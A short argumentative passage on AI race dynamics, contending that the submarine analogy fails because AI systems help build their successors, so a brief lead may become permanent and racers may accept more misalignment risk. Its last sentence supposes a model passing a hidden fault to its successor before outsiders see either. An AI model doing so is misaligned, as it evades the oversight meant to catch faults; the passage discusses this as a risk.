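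The comparison with submarines fails if a short lead in AI can become permanent, because AI systems, unlike submarines, help build their successors. Someone who believes that a few months could decide the contest will accept more risk of misalignment to win it. But hidden faults are also more dangerous when AI systems help build their successors, because a model could pass a fault on to the next one before any outsider had seen either model.
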